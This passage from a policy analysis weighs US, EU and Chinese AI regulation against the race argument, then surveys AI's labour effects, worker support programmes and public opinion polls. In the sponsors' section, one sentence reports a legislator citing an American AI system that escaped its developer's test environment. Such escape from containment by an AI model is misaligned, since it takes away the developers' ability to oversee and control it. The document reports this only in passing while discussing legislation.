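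The bill's duties increase with a developer's size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks and report serious incidents to the government. A developer that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and has revenue above $50 million would need a public safety plan and a yearly independent audit. A developer with more than $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire an outside verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, who could see its unredacted records at any time.

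The Commerce Secretary could also order a developer to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberweapon, certain crimes that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a loss of control. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

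In return, states could no longer impose their own duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. States could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. Unlike the 2025 ban, the proposal would replace the state rules it blocks with federal ones, which are stricter than SB 53 on audits and emergency powers.

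The sponsors argued for the bill by citing competition. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Trahan promised protection "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". Her Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin pointed to an American AI system that had escaped its developer's test environment that week, and argued that innovation and guardrails are both "necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries". Legislators can thus use the same rivalry to support opposite policies, depending on whether they think an accident or a delay would help China more.

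One definition in the bill could bring back the race argument. Verifiers would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The summary does not specify which benefits count. If a company counted staying ahead of China as one, fear of falling behind could justify weaker precautions.

The bill, H.R. 9925, was still with House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Senators were working on a separate draft that month. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would override state laws, require AI companies to take reasonable care, and let the government block unsafe models. In November, three House members published an outline of another bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan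 AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the bill's federal rules "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could go further. The main dispute in Congress is now less about whether to regulate frontier developers than about how easily the government could stop a model and whether states could add their own rules.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, circulated its own draft bill among congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Its damage thresholds are similar to the FRONTIER Act's, but it would make it harder to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the danger was foreseeable and imminent, and no other agency could suspend a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

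| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Not required | Yearly audits for large developers; licensed verifiers for the largest | Registered evaluators without a licence |
| Who can stop a model | Nobody, under this law | Commerce Secretary, with later court review | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| State laws on transparency, audits and incident reports | SB 53 is one of them | Overridden | Some overridden |

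Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI warned that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, and that Anthropic's business interests were behind the draft.

Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and criticises a longer defence by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino described the draft as a translation of existing proposals. He said it did not include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because some ideas, such as Dario Amodei's on pacing, were too new to put into legal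 language. Mowshowitz answered that a company's opening proposal sets the terms for later bargaining, so a weak one does damage even as a first step.

A court hearing protects a company against a political or mistaken order, so a developer in dispute with the government has reason to want one. But the draft's critics attributed the provision to ordinary commercial motives, which is a reason not to attribute every weak rule to fear of China.

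### The European Union's delays

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most comprehensive AI law in any large economy, and concern about competitiveness shaped it from the start. According to Chatham House, a British research institute, France and Germany cited this concern when they successfully pushed to weaken the rules for large general-purpose models during the final negotiations. Both countries had startups that hoped to compete with OpenAI.

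The pressure grew after Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in September 2024 that Europe was falling behind the United States and China and that its technology rules were part of the problem. In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. The European Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed a delay as part of a package of simpler digital rules. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed on new dates:

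- rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and policing moved from August 2026 to December 2027
- rules for AI inside products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

The stated aim of the whole package was competitiveness, but the Commission gave a more practical reason for the delay. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, and several governments had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. These problems were real, and a government that wanted strict rules might also have postponed them. But the Commission could instead have issued its own specifications or sped up work on the standards, and the wish to help European companies made delay the easier choice.

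Chatham House names industry pressure and fear of an American backlash as further causes. It reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50% in four years, to $175 million in 2025. The United States had threatened tariffs over European technology rules, so the pressure to loosen them came from an ally as well as from rivals.

The delays also did not change the rules most relevant to a race to superintelligence. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, including risk assessments and incident reports for the most capable models, and the Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Europe instead postponed protections for job applicants and borrowers. Its leaders feared losing markets and investment to commercial rivals, and few argued that Europe had to build superintelligence first.

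### China's binding rules

If regulation meant losing, China should have avoided it. Instead, its government adopted a series of binding rules while it was trying to catch up:

- Since March 2022, companies have had to register influential recommendation algorithms and let users turn off personalised recommendations.
- Since January 2023, providers have had to label realistic synthetic images, voices and video.
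- Since August 2023, public chatbots and image generators that can influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register before launch.
- Since September 2025, AI-generated content has had to carry hidden labels in its files, as well as visible ones where it might mislead people.

These rules are demanding. A 2024 standard requires developers to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and to show that at least 90% of sampled answers are acceptable. Much of the test concerns politics, including whether the model produces content that the Communist Party considers subversive. Regulators had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

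The Chinese government also softened or held back some AI rules to protect development, while keeping the ones it cared about most. The first draft of the 2023 chatbot rules required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate, which no developer could have done. After objections from industry and academics, the final version required only effective steps to improve data quality, and it exempted research and products that the public cannot use. It gives development and security equal weight. Plans for a general AI law appeared in the government's legislative programme in 2023 and 2024 but not in 2025.

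The rules delayed public releases at first. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August, after regulators had approved it. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by only about seven months on average. Companies could keep training models while they waited for approval, so a five-month delay in release did not set development back by as much.

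China has adopted binding rules and stayed in the competition, so such rules don't necessarily make a country drop out. They may still have held Chinese companies back, and nobody knows how close those companies would have come without them. China's record is also weak evidence about frontier safety rules, because its binding rules mostly concern content, consumers and political control, while a September 2025 framework that discusses loss of control is voluntary. Requiring developers to stop training until they had solved a safety problem would hold them back more than requiring a filter for forbidden topics.

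### Stated reasons and causes

Politicians give the reasons they expect to persuade people, and a single vote can have many causes. Lobbying explains much of the American record, even without any fear of China. The ban on state laws was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). It would have saved them the same compliance costs if they had no Chinese competitors. Ideology explains other parts of the record. Cruz blamed the ban's defeat partly on groups that wanted to "mandate woke AI", and the Justice Department joined a case about discrimination.

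These explanations predict different behaviour. A government driven mainly by fear of a rival would accept rules that protect its lead, such as security for model weights, and would be slow to sell that rival advanced chips. One that mainly wanted to please industry would oppose all costly rules and allow the chip sales. An ideological government would first attack the laws it found offensive, even if they had little effect on frontier models. The Trump administration's choice of Colorado fits ideology best, while its approval of sales of H200 chips to China fits industry pressure better than fear. The right was also divided. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) reports that Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, condemned the attempts to override state laws as "AI Amnesty".

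Votes and vetoes may still not show all of the race argument's influence. A legislator who expects opponents to call a bill a gift to China may weaken it before introducing it, or never write it. The failure of the strictest state bills is consistent with this, but separating this effect from lobbying would require evidence from the drafting process, such as successive versions of a bill and the objections to each. On present evidence, the race argument has strengthened campaigns that companies and ideological allies would have run anyway, and nobody has shown that it decided any of the American fights.

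### Whether regulation costs the lead

The race argument against AI rules is that they hand the lead to a rival. Compliance takes money and skilled staff, and testing can delay a release, while a rival that does not apply the same rules keeps working. With an American lead of only months, even a short delay could matter. Different rules in 50 states would multiply the costs, especially for small companies that cannot afford large legal departments.

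The strength of this argument depends on the rule. The Commission estimated that its whole digital package, which covers far more than AI, would save European businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Chatham House cites industry estimates that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026 alone. Administrative costs of that size cannot explain why Europe has so few frontier developers, which were already scarce before the AI Act applied to anyone. The Commission's estimate leaves out investment that strict rules may discourage, which could be larger but is hard to measure. The point about small companies also counts for little against SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, because their heaviest duties apply only to very large companies.

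An order to stop a model is more serious. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order followed by one final order could last 135 days, more than half of a seven-month lead. But it would bind only one developer. If other American companies had models nearly as good, the national lead would shrink only slightly, though the company that had to stop could lose a great deal. A rule that stopped every American developer at once would reduce the lead by the full length of the delay, unless China also slowed down.

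Supporters of regulation reply that some rules protect the American lead. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to plan how they secure their model weights, which addresses Leopold Aschenbrenner's fear that China could steal American advances. Outside checks might also make hospitals, banks and the public more willing to use AI, and wide use matters more than being first if Jeffrey Ding is right about how technologies make countries powerful. That benefit is plausible, but none of these laws has been in force long enough to show it.

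The other reply is the two-level-game argument that rules at home can make promises abroad believable. The FRONTIER Act would help because it would open the largest developers' records to licensed verifiers and let the Commerce Secretary stop a model. The Anthropic draft would help less because the government would need a judge's agreement to stop anything. But a domestic law alone would not persuade Beijing. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States sees no reason to bind itself by treaty when it can regulate its own companies.

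The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would also be poorly suited to carrying out an agreed slowdown. The Commerce Secretary could use it only against a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but the slowdown would apply to models that did not yet pose one. If an American president promised China to slow development, Congress would probably have to pass another law before the government could make American companies comply.

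## Labour data and programme evaluations: how much preparation is needed and how long it takes

If Congress passed such a law and AI development slowed by a year, how much help workers needed in that year would depend on how many people AI was putting out of work. They could get more help if support programmes started and took effect quickly.

### The job market in late 2026

The American unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The number of unemployed people fell by 913,000 over the year, but the number of people with jobs also fell, by 123,000. Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labour force shrank by about a million, and that people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. An ageing population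 and lower immigration could also shrink the labour force, so the unemployment rate is not much use for judging what AI has done.

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that economists at Goldman Sachs have counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers normally lay off around 1.7 million people. The same economists estimate that construction tied to data centres has 319,000 more jobs than the normal trend since 2022 would have produced.

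Subtracting one figure from the other does not show that AI has created 111,000 jobs. The layoff count misses hiring freezes and posts that companies leave empty when someone resigns. The construction figure is an estimate of growth above a trend, and the work ends when the buildings are finished. The construction jobs also go to different people from those laid off, since a graphic designer cannot quickly become an electrician.

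### Why companies' reasons for layoffs are weak evidence

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the reasons employers give for job cuts. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, a fall of 97%. By the end of November, the total for the year had reached 142,393 and AI was "back in a big way", according to the firm's Andy Challenger, quoted in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). AI did not get worse between May and October, so swings this large probably depend on which companies are cutting jobs and what they want to tell investors.

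A company that hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to blame AI for layoffs, because that makes the cuts look like progress. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) cites the investor Marc Andreessen, who has called AI a convenient scapegoat for downsizing. Other companies have an incentive not to mention AI, because they want to avoid blame for replacing people with software. New York added a question about automation to its official layoff notice in March 2025, and in the first months no company answered yes. California will require large employers to disclose the role of AI in layoffs from January 2027, but KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly* doubts that they will admit it.

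Even when a company honestly gives AI as the reason for layoffs, AI may not have replaced anyone. Some companies cut staff to pay for chips and software that don't do the work of the people who left.

### Fewer openings for young workers

Studies that don't rely on companies' explanations find the clearest signs of harm in hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University and their collaborators track employment using records from ADP, a large payroll company. By June 2026, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15% in July 2025 (Smith, 2026, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap for young workers grew mainly because employers hired fewer of them, and the declines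 were concentrated in occupations where AI tends to automate tasks rather than help people with them.

The Stanford economists tested several other explanations. The gap remained when they excluded technology firms and when they allowed for interest rates and remote work. But it shrank when they took education into account, and part of it began before people widely used generative AI. The gap is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. They therefore present the gap as consistent with an effect of AI but not as a measurement of one.

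Two other studies also find weaker hiring. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. People in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing jobs faster. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) combined 34.8 million job advertisements with data on the use of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. For each typical step up in exposure to agents (one standard deviation), growth in a company's job postings was 2.11% lower over the next six months. The drop was concentrated in non-senior jobs. The study measures exposure indirectly, by how each company's share price moves with the use of agents, so the measure may also reflect other things that investors believe about the company.

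Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates. They compared recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 with that of previous summers, because many graduates enter the job market in June, and then with that of older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not searching for one raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

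These results can all be true, because a graduate who cannot get a programming job may take one in a shop, which widens the Stanford gap without adding to unemployment. The evidence from Europe is no clearer. Youth unemployment in the euro area was 15.1% in early 2026, slightly above its 2023 average, and the European Central Bank, quoted in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), could not attribute the pattern to AI.

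Claims for unemployment benefits in California are also consistent with AI having a limited, uneven effect. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations through May 2026, but claims rose among exposed workers with degrees, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries. People who have never had a job usually cannot claim, so the data miss the group that the Stanford economists worry about, as would a programme for people who lose their jobs to AI.

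Older workers may still suffer more when they lose a job. Goldman's research found the largest losses among displaced workers aged 35 and over (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). The bank also expects AI to displace about one worker in 11, and notes that companies have tended to delay automation layoffs until recessions (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). One in 11 of today's American workers is about 15 million people. Many would find other work, but a recession could put a large number of them out of work at once, after years of reassuring figures.

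### What happened after the China shock

The best-studied recent case of workers losing their livelihoods to a sudden economic change is the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports into the United States from the 1990s. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson divided the country into 722 local labour markets and compared those whose industries faced more Chinese competition with those whose industries faced less. They used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries to separate the effect of Chinese supply from changes in American demand. They attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports.

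Government support replaced little of the lost income. For each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, yearly wage income in an area fell by about $550 per adult, while government payments rose by about $58 per person. Only 23 cents of the $58 came from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme meant for workers harmed by imports. Far more came from disability benefits, which people often keep until they retire.

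The damage also lasted much longer than the surge. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and colleagues later followed places and individual workers up to 2019. Employment in the affected places had more than recovered, but mostly because young people and immigrants took new jobs in services. Few former factory workers moved into those jobs. A region's employment figures can therefore recover even if the people who lost their jobs have not.

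AI affects offices across the country rather than a few factory towns, so fewer places may lose their main employer than during the China shock. But that shock eliminated an estimated 2.0 to 2.4 million American jobs over 12 years, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses, and Goldman's forecast covers about six or seven times as many workers.

### Retraining, wage insurance and cash

Trade Adjustment Assistance paid for retraining and extended unemployment benefits, and its two main evaluations disagree. In one, the research firm Mathematica and its partners compared participants with similar unemployed people in 26 states. Four years after losing their jobs, participants earned about $3,300 a year less than the comparison group. The evaluators estimated the programme's net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant.

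Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) found much better results. Government investigators decided whether each group of workers qualified for help, and some were more lenient than others. Because chance largely determined which investigator handled a case, Hyman could compare workers who got help with similar workers who did not. Trainees gave up about $10,000 in income while they studied, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total. By then, they no longer earned more per year than the comparison group.

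Hyman's method is more convincing than Mathematica's, because the people in Mathematica's comparison group may have lost jobs in healthier industries. Many of Mathematica's trainees also looked for work during the 2007–09 recession. But the results are partly compatible, since an evaluation that stops after four years includes most of the cost of training and only some of the benefit.

Randomised trials, in which a lottery decides who gets help, show that the kind of training matters. A trial of the main federal job-training programmes covered some 36,000 people in 28 areas. It found that help from career advisers raised earnings, but offering money for training had not raised them after 30 months. Year Up, which gives young adults six months of classes followed by a six-month internship, did far better. In a trial with 2,544 applicants, its participants were still earning about $8,000 a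 year more than the control group in the seventh year.

Year Up costs about $28,000 per person. At that price, training one person for each job lost in AI-attributed cuts up to November 2026 would cost about $4 billion, and training 15 million people would cost about $420 billion. Year Up's results may also not be repeated if AI is reducing openings for the entry-level jobs it prepares people for, in fields such as computing and finance.

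Wage insurance covers part of the gap when a displaced worker's new job pays less than the old one. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered it to workers aged 50 and over, and a comparison of people just above and below that age found that the insurance got recipients back to work sooner. Extra taxes from their earnings and lower benefit payments covered its cost. Wage insurance is therefore promising for older office workers, but not for graduates who have no previous wage to insure.

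Cash is the most general form of support. In an American trial partly funded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. The first group worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the second, and their income excluding the payments was about $1,500 a year lower. They were still much better off overall, but did not move into noticeably better jobs. The trial suggests that cash can protect people's incomes without making most of them stop working. It cannot show what would happen if a whole country received payments while jobs were disappearing.

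### What governments have offered workers

The United States has concentrated on training. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government directed the Labor Department to study AI's effects on work and support rapid retraining. The plan also describes a race for global dominance, so rivalry was part of the case for helping workers adapt. Separately, the budget law, from which the Senate had removed a proposed ban on state AI laws, opened federal student grants to job courses as short as eight weeks.

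That budget law also made it harder to keep Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. By January 2027, many adults will have to show 80 hours a month of work or similar activity to qualify, so someone who loses a job to AI could lose health cover as well. Supporters argued that the change would save money and encourage work, reasons unrelated to AI or China. Congress had already let Trade Adjustment Assistance stop accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, years before anyone proposed the Action Plan. Neither decision is good evidence that the AI race reduced support.

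Under China's AI Plus strategy, officials are to assess the risk to employment and favour uses of AI that create jobs. The government also plans to provide more than 30 million subsidised training places between 2025 and 2027 through a separate campaign. In December 2025, labour arbitrators in Beijing publicised a case in which a company had wrongly dismissed an employee after automating the job. The government presents these measures mainly as a way to keep employment stable, but its ambitious targets for AI use are speeding up the change that threatens jobs.

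The European Union has had a fund for displaced workers since 2006, and its rules have explicitly covered layoffs caused by automation since 2021. But in 2024 governments cut the fund's yearly limit from €186 million to €30 million, in 2018 prices, in a budget revision that increased funding for Ukraine, migration and defence. This looks more like crowding out than the American cases do, although the fund had often spent less than its limit and the rivalry was with Russia, not over AI. The EU's March 2025 skills strategy gives competitiveness as one of its main reasons for training more people.

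Singapore has gone further in combining training with income support. Since April 2025 it has paid up to S$6,000 over six months to people on lower and middle incomes who lose their jobs, if they look for work or take courses. Citizens aged 40 and over can also receive up to S$3,000 a month while they study full time. Ministers justified the payments as help for people facing a changing economy, without appealing to competition with a rival state.

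Across these cases, governments use competition to argue for skills training much more than for income support. This argument is easy to make for training because trained workers can help a country use AI. Governments need other arguments to win votes for supporting people who may never return to work.

AI companies have proposed more ambitious measures than governments have adopted. In October 2025 Anthropic published policy ideas grouped by how severe the disruption might be:

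- In almost any scenario, governments could subsidise training and close corporate tax loopholes.
- If disruption were moderate, they could create a version of Trade Adjustment Assistance for AI and tax computing power or the output of models.
- If change were very fast, they could set up public investment funds that own shares in AI, and find new ways to tax businesses.

Grouping the ideas this way allows for the fact that nobody knows how large the shock will be. Its weakness is that a government waiting until it is sure of the severe scenario would still have to design the fund, pass the law and find the money while people were losing their incomes.

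### How long preparation takes

The time between a decision and the first help for workers varies enormously.

| Measure | Decision | First help | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Trade Adjustment Assistance | 1962 | 1969 | 7 years |
| US pandemic cheques | March 2020 | April 2020 | About 2 weeks |
| Singapore's jobseeker payments | August 2024 | April 2025 | 8 months |
| US grants for short courses | July 2025 | July 2026 at the earliest | 12 months |

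Trade Adjustment Assistance took seven years to help anyone because workers had to prove that lower tariffs were the main cause of their job losses. Congress loosened the test in 1974. A programme for workers displaced by AI would have the same problem if it used a similar test, since even employers cannot or will not say reliably whether AI caused a layoff. A scheme that helps anyone who loses a job needs no such proof but costs more.

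The pandemic payments show that a rich country can send money quickly when it already has people's addresses and bank details. But Congress improvised with unemployment benefits, adding a flat $600 a week because many states' computer systems could not calculate a share of each person's previous wage. Most recipients got more than they had earned at work, while others waited weeks for any payment.

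Retraining takes longer than modernising benefit systems or enacting wage insurance. Setting up a programme takes about a year even when colleges and funding already exist, and good courses can take another year or more. Trainees lose income at first, and Mathematica's evaluation shows that they may still be behind after four years. A one-year slowdown in AI would therefore be long enough for either reform but too short to retrain a large workforce, let alone learn which courses worked.

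### Why support at home may need agreement abroad

Most governments rely heavily on taxing work. If AI shifts income from wages to the owners of companies and machines, tax revenue may fall just as more people need help.

In a hypothetical economy with an income of 100, 60 goes to wages and 40 to capital. If the government taxes wages at 30% and capital at 15%, it collects 18 + 6 = 24. If AI then shifts the split to 45 for wages and 55 for capital, revenue falls to 13.5 + 8.25 = 21.75. To collect 24 again, the government would have to raise the tax on capital to about 19%.

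But some of that capital can leave. Suppose a tenth of the 55 now going to capital moves abroad in response. At 19%, the 49.5 left yields about 9.4, so total revenue is only about 23. A rate of 21% would close the gap if nobody else left, but it gives more owners a reason to go. Governments may then face the same prisoner's dilemma over tax revenue as over safety, with each preferring to keep its rate low and let others lose the investment, even though all of them would collect more if they raised rates together.

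Growth would reduce the problem, and if AI also enlarged this economy by more than about 10%, revenue would recover at the old tax rates. Capital is also less mobile than assumed. A company can choose where to build a data centre, but it cannot easily move one afterwards, and it has to sell where its customers are. A sales tax or a charge on the use of AI models is therefore harder to escape than a tax on profits, although customers may pay much of it.

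Governments already use tax breaks to compete for AI investment. More than 30 American states offer them for data centres, and Virginia's sales tax exemption cost the state about $928 million in the 2023 financial year. In return, the states get construction work and property taxes but few permanent jobs.

The global minimum tax is the best test of whether countries can limit such competition. In October 2021, more than 135 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax wherever they operate. If a company pays only 5% in one country, that country can collect the missing 10%. If it doesn't, the company's home country can, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the company operates can. A tax haven then gains little by charging less, because another government can collect the difference. The rules took effect in many countries around the start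 of 2024, a little over two years after the agreement.

President Trump withdrew American support for the global minimum tax agreement on his first day back in office in January 2025, citing sovereignty and competitiveness. After the United States threatened to retaliate against countries that taxed its companies under the rules, the other members agreed in January 2026 to exempt American multinationals from the parts that let foreign governments tax profits earned elsewhere. Each country can still apply the minimum tax to profits that American companies earn there, but the agreement now constrains the companies that earn most of the money from AI less than it did.

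The minimum tax also has an exception that benefits data centres. A company can exclude from the top-up an amount of profit equal to a percentage of the value of its buildings and equipment in a country, eventually 5%. For a data centre worth $10 billion, that could shield $500 million of profit a year. The exception favours real investment over paper profits, but it also leaves governments room to compete for AI infrastructure.

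Countries can agree on taxes without trusting each other if the rules remove the gain from breaking the agreement. It is much harder to bind a powerful country that thinks the rules help its competitors. The United States needs foreign agreement less than most countries, since many of the leading AI companies are based there and would find it hard to leave. A small country with no such companies may do better by taxing sales than by waiting for a treaty.

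### The case for resilience

If shocks are hard to predict and their damage is slow to repair, one response is to make society better at absorbing them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, while accepting that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. They expect the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. They consider resilience the most neglected defence against AI's dangers, because they expect powerful models to be widely available whatever any one developer does.

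Kapoor and colleagues object to relying mainly on slowing AI capabilities, though they accept that a slower pace can provide valuable time. They also object to protecting every existing institution from change. In one of their examples, drug development, AI may find promising medicines faster, but clinical trials still take years. They would ask how to make trials faster while keeping them safe, whereas some people would assume that superintelligence will remove this obstacle and others would treat it as fixed.

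Two of the three had set out the economic side of this view earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. The paper argues that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags far behind its invention. If that holds across the economy, governments have years to adapt, and an American lead of a few months matters less than Aschenbrenner thinks. The labour data so far fit this account better than they fit sudden mass unemployment.

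But the lag may shrink. A hospital needs approval before it changes how it treats patients, but a company can stop hiring junior staff without permission. Criminals don't wait for regulators either, so some harms could spread faster than the benefits. If AI systems can learn a job without new equipment or years of reorganisation, changes that once took decades might take a few years. Legislatures would then fall behind even if they began reforming themselves now, and building resilience would take too long for the same reasons as retraining.

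This reply is strongest for slow measures, such as new schools, courts or tax systems, and weaker for money that a government can send within weeks. Resilience is still useful during a slowdown, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model faster preparation against disasters also makes restraint more attractive.

One way to save time is to pass a law now that automatically increases benefits when the job market deteriorates, so that nobody has to negotiate in a crisis. But a law triggered by a rise in the national unemployment rate would have done nothing in November 2026, when unemployment was 4.0% and young people in exposed occupations were already struggling to get hired.

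## Surveys and crisis exercises: what people want and what officials do under pressure

Creating automatic benefit increases or rules for AI developers requires votes in a legislature. Those votes depend partly on what the public wants and on whether fear of China changes people's minds. Polls can help measure both, but they are little help in predicting how officials would act in a crisis. The closest evidence on that comes from exercises in which people play the roles of governments and companies.

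### How fast Americans want AI to move

In an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and only 8% said too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. The center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, conducted the poll on 24–28 September 2026, less than two weeks after President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown.

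*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked about American AI companies, 47% said they should slow down and 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. But when asked to choose the greater danger, 52% named humans using AI to do harm and 33% named AI agents acting on their own. Much of the demand for caution therefore seems to come from fear of misuse, which a government can partly address without an agreement with a rival.

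Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys from 2026, all with random samples. He left out opt-in polls, which anyone can join, because their results can be very inaccurate. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew Research Center asked a random sample the same question, only 3% did.

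All five surveys found more negative than positive views of AI, but the size of the gap depended on the question. In March, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% said harm while 34% said good. In June, Pew asked whether people were more concerned or more excited and also offered a middle answer, which 37% chose. Another 52% were more concerned, and 9% were more excited.

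Offering "not sure" as an answer has a similar effect. In February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 63% of respondents said AI was advancing "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% were "not sure". The "too quickly" share was almost the same as in the AP-NORC poll, but fewer people chose the other two answers.

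Support for a halt depends much more on the alternatives offered. Roussel and colleagues cite polls in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable, more than twice the share who chose "stop" in the Quinnipiac poll. The results are compatible, because superintelligence is a narrower category than "powerful AI systems" and Quinnipiac's respondents could choose to slow down instead. AIPI, a group that campaigns for caution, found a similar effect with data centres in its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). Support for banning them locally fell from 57% to 38% when the question offered standards as an alternative. A single question about a ban can therefore make a moratorium look more popular than it is.

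### When the question mentions a rival

Most Americans think it is important for their country to lead in AI. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 people rated its importance at 6 or more out of 10. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 called it extremely or very important, and another 34% called it somewhat important. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% chose one of the top two answers, compared with 26% of those under 30.

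Few people would give up safety rules to get that lead. In 2025 Gallup polled Americans with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a research group that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. The survey also found that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If the same people answered both questions, at least 59% must have held both views.

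That question did not mention China, but others have. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about eight in ten voters preferred developing AI carefully to rushing to stay ahead of countries like China. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by his firm, Change Research. A majority still wanted stricter rules when warned that China might take the lead, and more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it.

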